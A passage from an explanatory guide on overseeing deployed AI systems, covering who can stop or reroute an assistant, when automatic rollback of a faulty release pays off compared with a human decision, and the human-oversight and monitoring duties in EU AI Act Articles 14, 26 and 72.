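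Rerouting and stopping also require people who can take over. If the shop has cut its customer-service team to a handful of people, it can't send them a tenth of its traffic. The shop should check this beforehand, ideally by routing some conversations to staff for an hour on a quiet day.

Who should act also depends on the scale of the problem. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. At the real-time layer, somebody corrects or blocks a single output, such as a wrong refund. At the systemic layer, developers look at results over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts, and may order retraining.

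Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An operator who has to wake three managers before stopping the assistant at night is in that position. The shop should let operators stop the assistant on their own and not punish them for honest mistakes. Restarting is less urgent, so it can wait for a second person.

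### Automatic rollback or a human decision

Automatic rollback can restore the previous version within minutes, while a human operator may be asleep. If a faulty release raises the failure rate from 5% to 25% in a system handling 50,000 conversations a day, it causes about 417 extra failures an hour. If the operator needs two hours to respond, automatic rollback prevents about 833 failures.

It also reverses good releases when the alert is false. With a share q of true alerts, automation is worthwhile if

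q × 833 > (1 − q) × harm from a needless rollback

When 15% of alerts are true, automatic rollback is worthwhile only if a needless rollback does no more harm than 147 failed conversations. Alerts are more likely to be true just after a release. If one release in ten is faulty, 67% of alerts are true, and the limit rises to about 1,700 failed conversations. The first hours after a release are therefore the best time to automate rollbacks, especially if the shop can compare users of the new and old versions at the same moment.

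Sometimes the release has nothing to do with the problem. Say the shop has just shortened its return period and put the new rule into the prompt. Customers are annoyed, and the thumbs-down rate turns red. An automatic rollback would restore the old prompt, and the assistant would again tell customers they have 30 days to return items. A judge that has become stricter could also trigger a rollback of an assistant that hasn't changed.

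Automation can also overcorrect. Software that rolls back after one bad hour and returns to the new version after one good hour may switch versions all day because of noise. A better design allows one automatic rollback and leaves the next step to a person. Rollbacks can be slow, too. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o took a day.

Blocking a bad release beforehand takes less work than reversing it. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how teams put principles such as safety and fairness into practice. They describe release pipelines that automatically block an update if it fails a safety threshold or its origin can't be verified. But many of the studies only propose a design or a prototype, and few test one in realistic use. The review also found that these mechanisms rarely connect the signals from a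 running system to a person accountable for responding.

Practitioners don't seem eager to automate the decision to intervene. When Naveed and colleagues asked them what monitoring tools should do better, automatic repair received 10% of the choices, recommended repairs 12% and automatic setup 19%.

Automatic repairs can also hide drift from the dashboard. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would change the monitoring of drift. If software retrains the fraud model whenever its accuracy falls, the accuracy line may stay flat even though the model needs retraining more often each month. The shop should therefore also chart the number of retrainings and rollbacks, and treat a rise from one a month to one a week as a warning even if accuracy looks steady.

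### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or choose job applicants. A lender's scoring model is covered, but the shop's customer-service assistant normally would not be, and the Act explicitly exempts fraud detection from the credit category.

Three articles matter most for a dashboard:

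| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its outputs and stop it safely |
| 26, duties of deployers | Deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system according to the provider's instructions; keep its automatic logs for at least six months |
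| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |

Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system, even when used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A bank that buys a scoring model therefore needs someone who can switch the model off and another way to handle loan applications in the meantime.

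These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

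None of the three articles mentions colours, false-alarm rates or detection delays, and the Act doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a deployer has "reason" to suspend use. Whether one alert with a 15% chance of being true is enough depends on how serious the possible harm is. A lender should agree with its lawyers beforehand which red lights would be reason to suspend use, and record why whenever it keeps the system running after a red light.
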